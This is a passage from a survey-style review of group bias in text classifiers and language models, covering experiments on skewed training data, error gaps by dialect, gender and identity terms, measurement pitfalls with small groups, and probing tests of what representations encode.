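Even without skew, a gap of 10 to 18 points remained. Ordinary training was also fairer when AAE made up 40% of the happy tweets than when it made up 50%. By Bayes' rule, the 40% mix lowers the log-odds of "happy" for AAE tweets by 0.41 relative to the balanced mix. This could offset an existing tilt towards "happy" for AAE, which might come from the encoder's earlier training or from differences in how clearly the tweets in each cell express a mood. Han and colleagues conclude only that skew in the training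 set is not the sole source of bias.

The biography experiments used BERT, a language model, as a fixed encoder, with training sets of about 30,000 texts. Under joint balance, fairness improved as α rose from 0 to 1, but overall accuracy did not. Beyond 1, the fairness of ordinary training dropped substantially. The gap shrank as the skew shrank and returned when the skew reversed, which is strong evidence that the skew caused it. Because the fairness score squares the gaps, it cannot show whether the reversed skew also changed which gender the classifier favoured.

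A range of 20% to 80% is also too narrow to show what happens when a group nearly disappears. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested that case on images in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits red or blue and trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones. They kept the share of blue images the same for both labels but reduced it from 50% to 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Accuracy on the blue images and the fairness scores both fell. The log-odds formula predicts no such effect, but it assumes unlimited data, and these networks saw very few blue images. When they correlated colour with the label instead, the models exploited the correlation and became more biased as it strengthened.

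### Skew by author, with no group named in the text

Tweets seldom state the author's group, so a classifier has to infer it from the wording. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested whether skewed training data still matters in that situation. They built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts and equal numbers from two groups of authors, but the ratio of positive to negative texts was four to one in the first group and one to four in the second. They trained a convolutional neural network, a common text classifier at the time, on three collections of tweets.

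| Task | First group / second group | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | White / Black | 47% / 23% | 21% / 63% |
| Mentions another user | White / Black | 49% / 16% | 17% / 35% |
| Mentions another user | Men / women | 24% / 12% | 13% / 23% |
| Mentions another user | Aged 18–34 / 35 and over | 25% / 10% | 16% / 26% |
| Hate speech | White / non-white | 80% / 2% | 12% / 49% |

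In all five cases, the group with more positive training texts had more false positives and fewer false negatives, whichever group the experimenters chose. The sentiment task uses the same source of tweets as Moji but has the opposite skew. The Black authors' tweets were mostly sad, and the classifier missed 63% of their happy ones. In the hate speech task, the classifier flagged 80% of the harmless tweets by white authors, a group that people rarely think of as the victim of such filters.

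To find out which words the classifier relied on, Liu and colleagues trained one network for the task and another to predict the writer's group. For each network they trained an explainer, a model that estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction, and measured how far the two sets of important words differed. With balanced data, the sets differed a lot and the groups received positive predictions at similar rates. As the data became more skewed, the sets became more alike and the gap in those rates grew. In one example, "yup" and "goin" led the classifier to label a cheerful message as negative.

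This supports the idea that the network learned clues about the author and used them as evidence. Style may not be the only clue, since younger and older people also tweet about different subjects. The analysis also assumes that words typical of a group are irrelevant to the task, which is doubtful for words such as "bussin".

As with Moji, the experimenters chose the skew, so the results show that skew causes gaps but not how large the gaps are in ordinary use. Resampling is also limited because it changes the number of female surgeons' biographies in the training set but not how those women wrote about their careers, including any differences in emphasis or detail from men's biographies.

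### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

The experiments with fixed encoders trained only the network's last layers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts all of a pre-trained language model on the new task. *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2024) compared fine-tuning on two sets of biographies of equal size. For the balanced set, it removed biographies of the larger gender in each occupation, while the other set kept the original gender split. The sizes need to match because removing biographies also leaves the model less to learn from. Fine-tuning on the balanced set reduced the gender gap for both models but did not eliminate it.

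Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found a still smaller effect in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on biographies without pronouns, and rebalanced the training set by dropping biographies of the more common gender in each occupation. Across occupations, the gaps with and without rebalancing had a correlation of 0.94. They also report that the gaps stayed relatively stable in size, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because it could be that high even if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion.

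In their statistical analysis, an occupation with a 10% higher share of women had, on average, a 6.5% higher ratio of women's TPR to men's, a much stronger link than any they found with the bias of the model before fine-tuning. This is compatible with the rebalancing result because the analysis compares occupations, which differ in more than their counts, while rebalancing changes the counts directly. Steed and colleagues argue that the gender share stands in for other features of the biographies, such as the context in which words appear, and that resampling does not change these features. In their tests, changing the associations in the training data affected the classifier only if it had not been pre-trained.

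The mix may have mattered more in the tweet experiments because the content of a tweet reveals less about its label than the content of a biography does. The pre-trained RoBERTa labelled 86% of the biographies correctly with 28 possible occupations, while the tweet classifiers reached only about 76% accuracy with two labels, even on rebalanced data.

Experiments with larger models have mostly used artificial cues instead of social groups. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with three common methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. They set the level of planted spurious correlation in the training data at either 10% or 90%. The models often did worse at the higher level, but not always, and no method was best in every case. They did not measure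 gaps between groups.

### Training a model on its own biographies

Training data increasingly includes text that other models wrote, so a new kind of experiment replaces human texts with generated ones. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human biographies from Bias in Bios. The occupations were equally frequent, but the genders were not balanced within them. The model then wrote new biographies, which became its next training set, and this continued for five rounds.

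The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human biography, and so wrote about half of the average text. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after reading three human examples. The researchers also compared continuing training from the previous round's model with restarting from the same earlier model each round.

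To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician, for human-written biographies it had not trained on. The table gives the root mean square gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women, in percentage points. The control run trained repeatedly on human text, and all the other runs start from the model after its first pass.

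| Round | Human text only | Seeded, carried on | Few-shot, carried on | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

In every round, every run on synthetic text had a larger gender gap than the human-only control. Repeated training damaged even the control, whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 35%. But the control's gender gap did not grow, so this damage does not explain the increase in the other runs.

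Proskurina and colleagues call the effect "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before other signs of damage. The first rounds fit that description. In the seeded run that continued, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points in round 1, while the MMLU score barely moved. By round 5, the model recognised female attorneys 49 points less often than male attorneys, compared with 21 points after training on human text. It recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, compared with 9 points after training on human text.

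The few-shot run that continued is harder to interpret. Its gender gap rose to 18.8 points in round 2, then fell almost to its starting value. The attorney gap disappeared, but the nurse gap grew from 9 to 29 points and the teacher gap from 1 to 25. Accuracy on the two-way occupation question fell from 80% to 72%, and the MMLU score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. A model that gives the same answer for every biography in an occupation has no gender gap there, so some of the apparent recovery may reflect lost ability.

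The gaps also jump by several points from one round to the next, and each round has a single figure, with no measure of variation between repeated runs. The difference from the control is therefore more reliable than the round-to-round changes in any column. It is also unclear how much of the change comes from skew as defined here. The human openings in the seeded runs often include a pronoun, so the number of men and women in each occupation probably stayed about the same. The wording did change, and it may have become more typical of each gender and occupation. Proskurina and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

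### Skew among the examples in a prompt

Users can turn a large language model into a classifier by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt. In this method, called in-context learning, the examples influence the model's answers but do not change its weights. The examples can also be skewed, and whoever writes the prompt fully controls that skew.

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, asked 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to diagnose skin lesions and collapsed lungs from medical images. They kept the number of examples in the prompt fixed and changed how much more often one group's examples had the disease. For most combinations of model and dataset, the predictions followed the examples. The gap in the share of positive predictions between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients moved by up to about 30 percentage points for skin images, and the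 gap between men and women moved by about 10 points for chest X-rays.

The three models could identify skin tone accurately but were much worse at identifying a patient's sex from an X-ray. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why the results differed between the two datasets. Their explanation agrees with the theory for text, in which an attribute that the classifier identifies poorly adds less to the log-odds. Two datasets are too few to separate this explanation from other differences between skin photographs and X-rays.

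Equalising the disease rates did not always prevent a gap. GPT-4o predicted malignancy at similar rates for both skin tones when given no examples, but about 10 percentage points more often for dark-skinned patients when given examples balanced across the groups.

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote out records on income, criminal reoffending and credit as sentences and gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples. In one condition they drew the examples at random, which on average preserves the skew in the data. In another, half the examples came from the disadvantaged group and half had the favourable label. Balanced examples gave a smaller difference in true positive rates between groups than random ones in only two of six tasks. For reoffending, the difference by sex fell from 0.20 to 0.03, but the difference by race rose from 0.52 to 0.68. With no examples,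 the difference by race was 0.78, so the model already had a large gap that the balanced prompt did not remove.

They also found that the choice of test set affects the measured gaps. On the income data, they compared 512 test records with equal numbers in every cell to 512 drawn at random. Averaged over eight prompting methods, the demographic parity gap was 138% larger on the random sample and the gap in true positive rates was 50% larger. A skewed test mix produces the first increase, but the second is more surprising because the true positive rate does not depend on the mix. It probably arises because a random sample contains few high-earning women, so chance errors in that cell are large, and they don't cancel out in the average because each gap is an absolute value. Using equal numbers of test texts in every cell, as in Moji, avoids this problem, but the resulting accuracy applies to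 a population in which every combination is equally common.

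## Observation: error gaps on naturally skewed text

Controlled experiments show that skew causes error gaps, but the experimenters choose how strong the skew is. To learn how large the gaps are in practice, researchers run classifiers on naturally skewed text and compare error rates between groups. Most of this work concerns predicting occupations from biographies or detecting abusive comments. Because the researchers do not vary the skew, any gap they find may have several causes.

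### Gender and occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on Bias in Bios. The simplest used only a list of the words in each biography. Another used the average of the biography's word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words appear. The most complex was a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and gives some more weight than others.

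They then calculated the TPR gap for women in each occupation and compared it with the share of women in that occupation. They repeated the analysis after "scrubbing" the biographies of first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". The table gives the correlation across the 28 occupations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Classifier | Full text | Scrubbed text |
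|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The classifiers tended to recognise women better in occupations with more women, and men better in occupations with more men. Scrubbing reduced these gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but some occupations kept large gaps. The correlations between the gaps and the gender split fell much less than one might expect, because a correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the split, not how large they are.

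Scrubbed biographies still contain words such as "husband" and "women". A separate classifier could identify the subject's gender from the scrubbed biographies 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the occupation classifier detects gender equally well, the log-odds formula implies that a biography that looks like a woman's would add about 0.56 to the log-odds of "nurse" over "surgeon", down from 1.81 with perfect identification. The gaps should therefore be smaller but in the same direction, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found. They also raise another possible explanation, that men and women may have different specialities within an occupation.

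#### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The word-list classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would recognise about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men. Women would therefore make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised, and a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than in the original pool.

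De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such a classifier compounds the imbalance. They prove that this happens whenever the underrepresented gender also has the lower TPR. The ratio of women to men among the surgeons found is the original ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two TPRs:

(146 / 854) × (0.545 / 0.71) = 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131.

Repeated use would make the effect larger. If each round's candidates were the surgeons the classifier correctly identified in the previous round, and the TPRs stayed the same, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to 7.2% after three rounds and 1.2% after ten. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the recurrent network, in which the gap also widened as a gender's share fell. Both calculations ignore people who enter an occupation by another route, so neither is a forecast.

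They connect the result to an idea from political philosophy, that people should avoid actions that both harm someone because of an earlier injustice and make that injustice worse. On this view, the cause of the original imbalance matters morally, although it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

#### Bias amplification

Bias amplification compares the skew in a model's predictions with the skew in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of image labelling. For each label, they find the group overrepresented in the training data. They subtract that group's share of the label in the training data from its share of the label in the model's predictions, then average the differences over the labels. A positive number means the predictions are more skewed than the data.

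A TPR gap depends on whether individual predictions are correct, but amplification depends only on the totals. The normal-distribution example from the theory section shows how much the two can differ on test tweets with the usual 80/20 skew, in which 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE.

| Classifier | TPR for "happy", AAE / SAE | TPR gap | AAE share of tweets predicted happy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
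| Dialect only | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 100% | +20 points |
| Content and dialect | 95% / 62% | 33 points | 84% | +4 points |
| Content and dialect, with dialect at 65% of its usual weight | 93% / 71% | 22 points | 80% | 0 |
| Content only | 84% / 84% | 0 | 70% | −10 points |

The content-only classifier treats the two dialects equally, but its predictions are less skewed than the data because its mistakes mix the groups. The classifier that gives dialect 65% of its usual weight reproduces the 80% share exactly, but still recognises happy AAE tweets far more often than happy SAE ones. A lack of amplification is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats groups alike.

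Wang and Russakovsky revised the measure in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021). The original counts a group as overrepresented if it has more than an even share of a label. In a dataset that is 70% male, a label whose examples are 60% male would count as male, although women's 40% share of it is larger than their 30% share of the dataset. The revised measure compares each group's share of a label with its share of the dataset. It also separates the attribute's effect on the predicted label from the label's effect on the predicted attribute. Only the first effect matters for a classifier that does not predict attributes.

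### Language models that predict occupations

A large language model can classify biographies from a prompt, without labelled training examples. Its errors then cannot come from a skewed task dataset, although its pretraining text may well contain similar associations.

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, used 16 open models with 360 million to 9 billion parameters to classify 30,000 biographies, each into one of the 28 occupations. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 75%, compared with the 86% that Steed and colleagues reached by fine-tuning RoBERTa.

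Kher and colleagues measured the gap between the occupations predicted for men and women as the share of women whose predictions would have to change to give both genders the same distribution. The gap was between 21% and 29% for the 14 models with accuracy above 45%. The lowest gap, 13%, belonged to a model with only 29% accuracy. The measure extends demographic parity to many labels, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap on these biographies, because the true occupations are distributed differently by gender.

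Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, measured error gaps on a reduced version of the dataset. Llama-3.1 had an overall true positive rate gap of 6.1 points between men and women, but a root mean square gap of 28.5 points across occupations. For Llama-3.2, the gaps were 4.5 and 25.6 points. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure, which makes both models look much more even than they are.

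Even a gap measured within a single occupation could reflect differences between men's and women's biographies. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* by putting different first names in the same biographies. For each occupation, they took 135 biographies of men and 135 of women, without names or pronouns, and inserted each of 470 names in turn. Four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters then predicted the occupation.

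For occupations with a clear gender bias, the models had higher true positive rates (TPRs) when the name matched the majority gender. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the TPR and how often women have the name was 0.68 for dietitians, 93% of whom are women, and −0.55 for pastors, 24% of whom are women. In one example, the model correctly identified a dietitian when the name was Bonnie but predicted "personal trainer" when it was Hunter. These correlations show that the name influences the answer, but they don't measure how much it changes the TPR.

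In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) found a small AUC difference between women and men, about 0.02 to 0.045, for GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model. Each AUC compares biographies only with others of the same gender. If the model gave every woman a slightly higher score for "nurse", neither AUC would change, but a single cut-off would label more women than men as nurses. The result is therefore compatible with substantial TPR gaps.

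Results are similar on a related task, *WinoBias*, in which a model has to decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) showed four models three examples, then scored them on sentences whose grammar makes the referent unambiguous.

| Model | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.4% | 96.8% |
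| Llama 3 8B | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Mistral 3 7B | 98.9% | 86.3% |
| Falcon 40B | 90.1% | 74.9% |

Across occupations, each model's bias with a task prompt had a correlation of at least 0.94 with its bias without one. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the number, balance and stereotypical content of the examples in the prompt changed. The choice of examples could reduce the size of the bias but hardly changed its pattern, which suggests that much of the bias was in the model before prompting.

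### Identity terms and toxicity scores

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described the equivalent problem for abusive comments in 2018. Words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in the toxic training comments, and the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues later found a similar imbalance in a set of 1.8 million comments. Overall, 8.0% were toxic, but the share was 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay or lesbian people.

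The odds of a "toxic" label are about 4.6 times as high for comments that mention gay or lesbian people as for all comments, and about twice as high for comments that mention men. Studies that merge all identities into one attribute hide this difference.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API, a service that scores comments for websites. For the later version, the developers had added training comments to even out the share of toxic comments among those containing certain identity words. The test set had 77,000 simple sentences, half of them clearly toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms. The table gives two of their measures, the AUC that detects false alarms and the average equality gap for harmless sentences (labelled "score shift").

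| Term | False-alarm AUC, early version | False-alarm AUC, later version | Score shift, early version | Score shift, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

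More often than not, the early version scored harmless sentences with "homosexual" higher than toxic sentences without it. The later version usually ranked such pairs correctly, but it still scored a harmless sentence with "gay" above a harmless one without it 97% of the time. The shift had become smaller than the gap between harmless and toxic scores, so the AUC improved although the association remained.

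Because the templates are the same for every term, neither difficulty nor careless labelling can explain these differences. They are good evidence that the classifier responds to the words themselves. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and more variation between identities. Scores were most biased towards toxicity for comments about Black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people, and least for comments about men, Christians and Asian people. The later version did better for most identities on short comments, but its results over all comments changed much less.

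### Dialect and the people who label the data

Dialect is a sensitive attribute of the author, and the comment may not mention any group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the main studies. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that common hate-speech datasets link features of AAE with toxic labels. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or by self-identified African Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often for AAE than for SAE.

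A higher rate of predicted abuse for one group is not necessarily an error gap, because that group's tweets could contain more abuse. But Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. If annotators without that information overestimate how offensive African American English is, a classifier that learns their labels perfectly will do the same.

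The experiment does not show which of the two labels is right or how much of the twofold difference comes from labelling. Annotators who know the dialect may understand the tweet better, or they may hesitate to criticise a Black author. Sap and colleagues (2022) later found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, which supports the idea that annotators' attitudes matter.

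### Commercial services and language models as moderators

The clearest evidence about deployed services comes from test sentences with known answers. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains pairs of sentences that share a slur or swear word but differ in whether they are hateful. One harmless example is "We fought hard for queer rights." According to Sabadin and colleagues, two commercial moderation services and two fine-tuned models correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and the commercial services did worst. All four labelled almost all the harmless swearing correctly.

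This contrast fits the skew explanation. Swear words are common in harmless text, but harmless uses of a slur come mostly from the group it targets and may hardly appear in training data. In another study from 2021, a widely used scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Hartmann and colleagues cite audits from 2021 and 2025 in which commercial hate-speech detectors performed worse for LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities.

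Language models used as moderators also flag comments about different groups at very different rates. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to label CivilComments texts in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*. It flagged comments that mention Muslims 22.8 percentage points more often than comments that mention Christians. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in toxicity, since the share of toxic comments varies by identity.

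A small difference in flagging rates can also mislead, because a model that flags nothing has no gap. Kher and colleagues analysed how 56 models from 2023 and earlier classified 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people. Four models had an accuracy of 70.6% and no gap, which is what a model would get by calling every comment harmless. Only six of the 56 were more accurate, including Llama 2 7B, which was right 72.0% of the time and had a gap of 23 points.

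Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems in eleven languages could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones that look similar. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

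They also found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be treated most fairly if researchers report only false positives. For example, a system that doesn't understand Arabic and flags nothing written in it would produce no false positives for Arabic speakers, but it would also fail to protect them from abuse.

### Skew, labels and difficulty

An error gap on natural data can come from the mix of training data, biased labels, or one group's texts being harder to classify. Borkan and colleagues' measures can partly distinguish these causes. The researchers simulated several faults in a classifier's scores and calculated every measure for each one.

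| Simulated fault | AUC within the group | False-alarm AUC | Shift, harmless comments | Shift, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the group's scores are too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| The group's toxic and harmless scores overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.48 | −0.48 |

An association between a group and toxicity would raise the scores of all the group's comments. If the group's comments were harder to classify, the toxic and harmless scores would instead be closer together. The scores on real comments showed signs of both. The AUC within a group was often low, and harmless comments tended to score too high and toxic ones too low. False alarms were also more common than missed abuse, which suggests that the scores shifted upward as well as overlapping.

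Researchers cannot tell how much of these patterns comes from skew and how much from biased labels, since both can teach a classifier that a group's comments are toxic. To distinguish the two, they need outside information, such as the annotator experiment or sentences whose labels are beyond dispute. Label bias is probably a smaller problem in Bias in Bios, where the occupation comes from the biography's first sentence, than in datasets where strangers judge whether a comment is offensive.

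For occupations, a more serious alternative explanation is that some texts are harder to classify. Skew would link the gaps to gender shares, but the same link would appear if members of the minority gender in an occupation tended to write less typical biographies. In a fine-tuning experiment by Steed and colleagues, rebalancing left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged, which suggests that differences in the texts matter for pre-trained models.

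The choice of test texts can also create a difference. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of comments on a gardening site and 50% on a politics site, regardless of which religion they mention. If 90% of the test comments about Christians come from the gardening site and 90% of those about Muslims come from the politics site, it will flag 14% of the comments about Christians and 46% of those about Muslims. The 32-point difference would come entirely from the sites. CivilComments has a milder form of this risk, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some comments for identity labelling so that raters would see identity mentions often.

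### Small groups and summary statistics

Even with perfect labels, small groups give unreliable estimates. If a classifier has a true TPR of 70% for the 34 or so female rappers in the Bias in Bios test set, the measured rate will have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A measured gap of 15 points between male and female rappers could therefore be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 2 points at the same TPR would require about 1,050 texts from each group.

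Chance errors also inflate the root mean square gap, because squaring makes them all positive and they cannot cancel out. If all 28 occupations had a true gap of zero, a TPR of 70% and 50 test biographies of each gender, the root mean square gap would still be about 9 points on average. Chance alone would produce the 28.5 points that Lin and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1 only if each occupation had about five biographies per gender.

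Sampling error also inflates the measured difference between the best- and worst-served groups, and the inflation grows with the number of groups. If a system is equally accurate in eleven languages and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the measured difference between the best and worst languages will average about 9.5 points. Sabadin and colleagues warn that such gaps are inflated even when the service is equal, and that the usual method of computing intervals for them is unreliable.

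Hartmann and colleagues measured how many queries an outside auditor needs to estimate the difference in AUC between groups. With 250 biographies, sampled evenly across groups and labels, the estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was off by 0.043 on average, about as much as the difference itself. Reducing the average error to 0.02 took about 1,750 biographies. Their own method reached that error with 340. It keeps two small models that fit the answers so far but imply the largest and smallest possible gaps, and then queries the texts on which the two models' predictions differ most.

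Uneven samples make estimates of the gap between groups less accurate. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors, each holding some of the CivilComments texts. When the auditors had similar mixes, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap between Christian and Muslim mentions covered a range of 0.14. With very different mixes, the range was 1.81, out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Averaging the 20 estimates does not solve this, because an auditor with three comments about Muslims would count as much as one with 300. Adding up the auditors' counts before calculating the rates gives the same answer as a single audit of all the texts.

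## Tests of what the classifier encodes and what it uses

An error gap between dialects does not show how the classifier produced it. The claim that a classifier "learned" dialect may mean any of three things. Dialect may correlate with mood in the training tweets, which anyone can check by counting. The classifier's representation of a tweet, the vector of numbers its encoder produces, may contain enough information for another program to identify the dialect. Or the prediction may depend on dialect, so that changing only the dialect would change the label.

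Each claim can be true without the others. A classifier that cannot recognise dialect will not use it, however skewed the training data. An encoder pretrained on other text may represent dialect even when the task data is not skewed. A language model can respond to a first name in a biography even without training on gender-skewed biographies.

### Recovering the attribute from the representation

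Elazar and Goldberg designed the standard test of what a representation contains. It has four steps.

1. Train an encoder and a classifier together on the main task, such as sentiment. Their encoder was a small recurrent network that read a tweet word by word and produced one vector.
2. Freeze the encoder and use it to turn tweets into vectors.
3. Train a new network, the attacker, to predict the author's group from the vectors alone. The attacker has no access to the tweets or the encoder.
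4. Test the attacker on vectors from other tweets. With two equally common groups, guessing gives 50%. If the attacker does better, the attribute has leaked. If no attacker can do better, the representation is "guarded".

The attacker needs balanced training and test data even when the classifier was trained on skewed data. Suppose a vector records a tweet's mood perfectly but nothing about its dialect. In the 400/100/100/400 mix, an attacker that answers "AAE" for every happy tweet and "SAE" for every sad one is right 80% of the time. With 250 tweets in each cell, the same rule is right 50% of the time. If only the test tweets were balanced, an attacker trained on the skewed mix would learn to rely on mood, which points to the wrong dialect for half of the test tweets, so its accuracy would understate the leakage.

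Elazar and Goldberg ran the test on classifiers trained with and without an 80/20 skew. For comparison, they trained the whole network to predict the attribute directly from the text.

| Main task | Attribute | Direct prediction | Leakage, balanced training | Leakage, 80/20 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | Dialect (labelled "race") | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mentions another user | Dialect (labelled "race") | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
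| Mentions another user | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Skewed training data increased leakage in all four cases, but the effect was large only in the sentiment task. There, the attacker trained on the balanced classifier's vectors achieved 43% of the above-chance accuracy that direct prediction achieved, compared with 69% for the attacker trained on the skewed classifier's vectors. In the other three cases, leakage rose by 0.3 to 3.9 points.

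The balanced column is more surprising because the vectors still contain dialect, even though dialect carries no information about mood in that training set and the log-odds formula gives it no weight. Words such as "bussin" may partly explain this, because an encoder that keeps them for their mood also keeps their dialect. Pre-trained encoders contain even more information about sensitive attributes. Attackers given the output of DeepMoji, the encoder used in most experiments on the Moji tweets, recovered dialect 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%, about as well as direct prediction. Dialect was therefore available to the classifiers in those experiments before they were trained on skewed data.

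Elazar and Goldberg's test shows only that information about demographic attributes is present, so it cannot establish their conclusion that text classifiers "likely condition on" those attributes. A firmer conclusion is possible when the information is absent. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairNVT* that if a representation is statistically independent of the attribute, every prediction computed from it is independent too, which guarantees demographic parity.

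That guarantee is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, one attacker's failure does not prove independence, because a better attacker might succeed, and leakage can remain even after training designed to remove it. Second, demographic parity does not guarantee equal true positive rates (TPRs). The classifier in the earlier example labelled half of each dialect's tweets happy but recognised happy AAE tweets twice as often as happy SAE ones. If the representation were only that classifier's yes-or-no answer, no attacker could recover the dialect from it, even though the TPRs differ.

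### Information that the classifier does not need

Researchers outside the field of fairness call the attacker a probe and use it to study which properties of language a network represents. Their results show that a probe can easily find information that a classifier does not use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a training set of 69,652 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the labels. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large random sample of pairs with mixed tenses.

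Probes recovered the tense of new sentences about equally well from networks trained on past-tense pairs and networks trained on mixed ones. For one simple network, which adds up word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test on artificial data, networks encoded a property that the researchers had distributed at random across the labels.

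These small networks predate current language models, but recent reviews give the same caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

### Probes that learn the wrong feature

A probe can also be an unreliable test of whether a classifier encodes an attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on features of the main task even when the attribute's own features would give it perfect accuracy.

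Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for gender and one for occupation, and that gender and occupation are correlated among the people whose gender is hardest to read.

| | Gender number | Occupation number | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female surgeons | +3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
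| Male nurses | −3 | +1 | 3 | 1.41 |

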